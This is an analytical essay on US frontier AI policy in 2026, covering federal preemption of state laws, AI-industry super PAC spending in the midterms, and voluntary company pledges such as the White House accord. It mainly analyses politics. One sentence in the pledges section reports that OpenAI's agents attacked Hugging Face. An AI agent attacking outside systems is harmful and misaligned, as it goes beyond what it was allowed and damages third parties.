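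The June proposal combined a three-year preemption of state laws with new federal rules. It would also have put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group said the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Less than two weeks later, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote that companies would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court. Doug Fiefia, a signatory and the Republican author of the Utah bill, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

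The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The ban would have covered most of SB 53 and the audits that Illinois requires. Trahan's November outline replaced it with a federal minimum that would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

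A federal law that sets only a minimum standard, and lets states go further, is worth much less to a company than one that replaces state law. Suppose state laws would cost a developer 10 units a year and a federal law would cost 8. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the developer saves 2 units. If it sets only a minimum and stricter states add 3 units, the developer pays 11, which is 1 more than under state laws alone. A company could therefore support one version and oppose the other without changing its opinion of the safety rules.

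In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He expected about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is weak evidence of what companies spend on complying with state laws.

At a panel in December 2026, CCIA's president Matt Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies wanted a consistent national approach (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Companies should find his proposal acceptable if they mainly object to differences between states, but if they object to the duties the laws impose,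 they should prefer differing weak laws to one strong law.

The November 2026 elections made Congress less likely to pass a law that simply cancels state rules. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans can block a strict law and Democrats can block preemption. Companies that are content with SB 53 and the current weak state laws can gain from a deadlock, while companies worried about what California or Illinois will pass next have a reason to bargain.

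### Election spending

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes one affiliate for Democratic candidates, another for Republican candidates, and a non-profit that could run advertisements without naming its donors.

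A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stricter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections. This condition has limited effect if the non-profit can then spend other donations on elections.

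| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The network supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway, so its higher success rate is not a sign of greater influence.

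The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Governor Hochul had already signed a much weaker version of his bill by then, but this concession did not persuade the industry's donors to stop opposing him. They may have wanted to deter legislators elsewhere, a motive that did not depend on how strong the New York law was.

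Defeating Bores lost Leading the Future some of its donors. OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sledge found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's aims had not changed, but it avoided the races in which its support might have hurt a candidate.

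Its affiliates spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They spent $4.1 million by one count and $4.8 million by another (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. Voters who disliked data centres for raising their electricity bills did not necessarily want safety audits, so the result is an uncertain guide to support for frontier AI laws.

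Leading the Future also failed to win the agreement of a candidate it supported. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help and will be able to vote on whether federal law overrides SB 53.

### Pledges and the power to withdraw them

A company can usually take back a voluntary measure. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for slowing frontier AI: letting outside evaluators work inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and international cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Musk said he agreed with Amodei, but his agreement did not commit xAI.

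On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

| Measure | Who joined | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Any part of it, as the company did in February 2026 |
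| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators' access to staff and models |
| Call for mandatory national rules | OpenAI | Its support, in public or through private lobbying |
| White House accord | Six companies | All of it, without a legal penalty |

Some of these steps would be harder to reverse than others. Unless a contract forbids it, an evaluator who loses access can say so publicly, which makes it difficult for a company to withdraw access quietly. Outsiders are less likely to notice when a company stops lobbying for a law. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published frameworks, though they can still weaken those frameworks openly.

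The accord could be self-regulation meant to forestall a law. However, OpenAI, one of the signatories, had publicly called for mandatory rules only weeks earlier. It may have seen the accord as a temporary measure, or have found it awkward to refuse an invitation from the president. If OpenAI supported a bill that made the accord's audits compulsory, that would suggest it saw the accord as temporary. Companies that wanted the accord to replace a law would probably oppose such a bill, or cite the accord as a reason to delay it.

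### Whether pledges reduce demand for a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary environmental programmes reduce support for strict regulation most when a whole industry joins. Industry-wide participation should be easier to arrange in frontier AI than in forestry because there are so few companies. Transformer named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of developers large enough for SB 53's main duties. All four signed the accord, but only two promised to admit outside evaluators. This evidence suggests that the accord should reassure people more than the promises to admit evaluators, even though embedded evaluators might be better at finding dangerous models.

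All six signatories are American, however, and one, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Voters who worry about Chinese developers or about models that anyone can download may not consider participation complete. The environmental experiments also did not examine what happens when a participating company visibly fails. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months before the accord. With so few companies, one serious accident could discredit the whole accord, because people can't dismiss the company responsible as an unimportant exception.

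No published poll appears to have asked the same people or the same question before and after the accord. The nearest evidence is an NBC exit poll on 3 November, five weeks after the signing, in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That poll and the ones Wiblin cites asked different questions, so they can't show whether support for regulation rose or fell, but they make it unlikely that the accord reassured most of the public.

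Even with a good before-and-after poll, it would be hard to separate the accord's effect from that of the election campaign. A survey experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could tell some respondents about the accord and others that a signatory had broken its promise, to test whether one breach is enough to undo any loss of support for strong laws.

Legislators did not become noticeably less active after the accord. House members from both parties then formed a caucus on AI safety, and Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require more of developers than her first. But Democrats had just won control of Congress, and they might have demanded even more without the accord.

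### Telling the motives apart

Four motives could explain most of the developers' support for regulation, and each predicts different behaviour.

| Motive | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Supports strict rules even if they cost it more than its competitors, and lets stricter state laws stand |
| Burdening rivals | Supports rules that it already meets, and opposes those under which it would have to catch up |
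| One national rule | Accepts strict duties if they replace state laws, and loses interest if they do not |
| Fear of something worse | Supports a mild rule while a stricter one is likely, and opposes both once the danger has passed |

Developers' responses to the revised FRONTIER Act could help distinguish these motives, because the bill would add stricter national duties while leaving stricter state ones in place. A developer that only wants a single set of rules has little reason to support it. A developer that supports it while Republicans could still block it in the Senate is less likely to be doing so for fear of something worse. Anthropic's position will be especially informative because its own draft would override some state laws and its business could benefit from rules modelled on its existing practices.

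California's voluntary auditing system makes it possible to judge developers by what they do rather than by what they tell legislators. Hiring an approved auditor would be a larger commitment than backing SB 813 or AB 1405, which would have required little of a developer. In 2024, Anthropic mentioned private regulators as one way to give companies stronger incentives, an idea close to SB 813's. Once California begins approving auditors, developers can hire one without waiting for Congress or their competitors. A company might still hire an auditor mainly to defend itself in court, so the details would matter, especially whether it let the auditor examine unreleased models and publish unfavourable findings.
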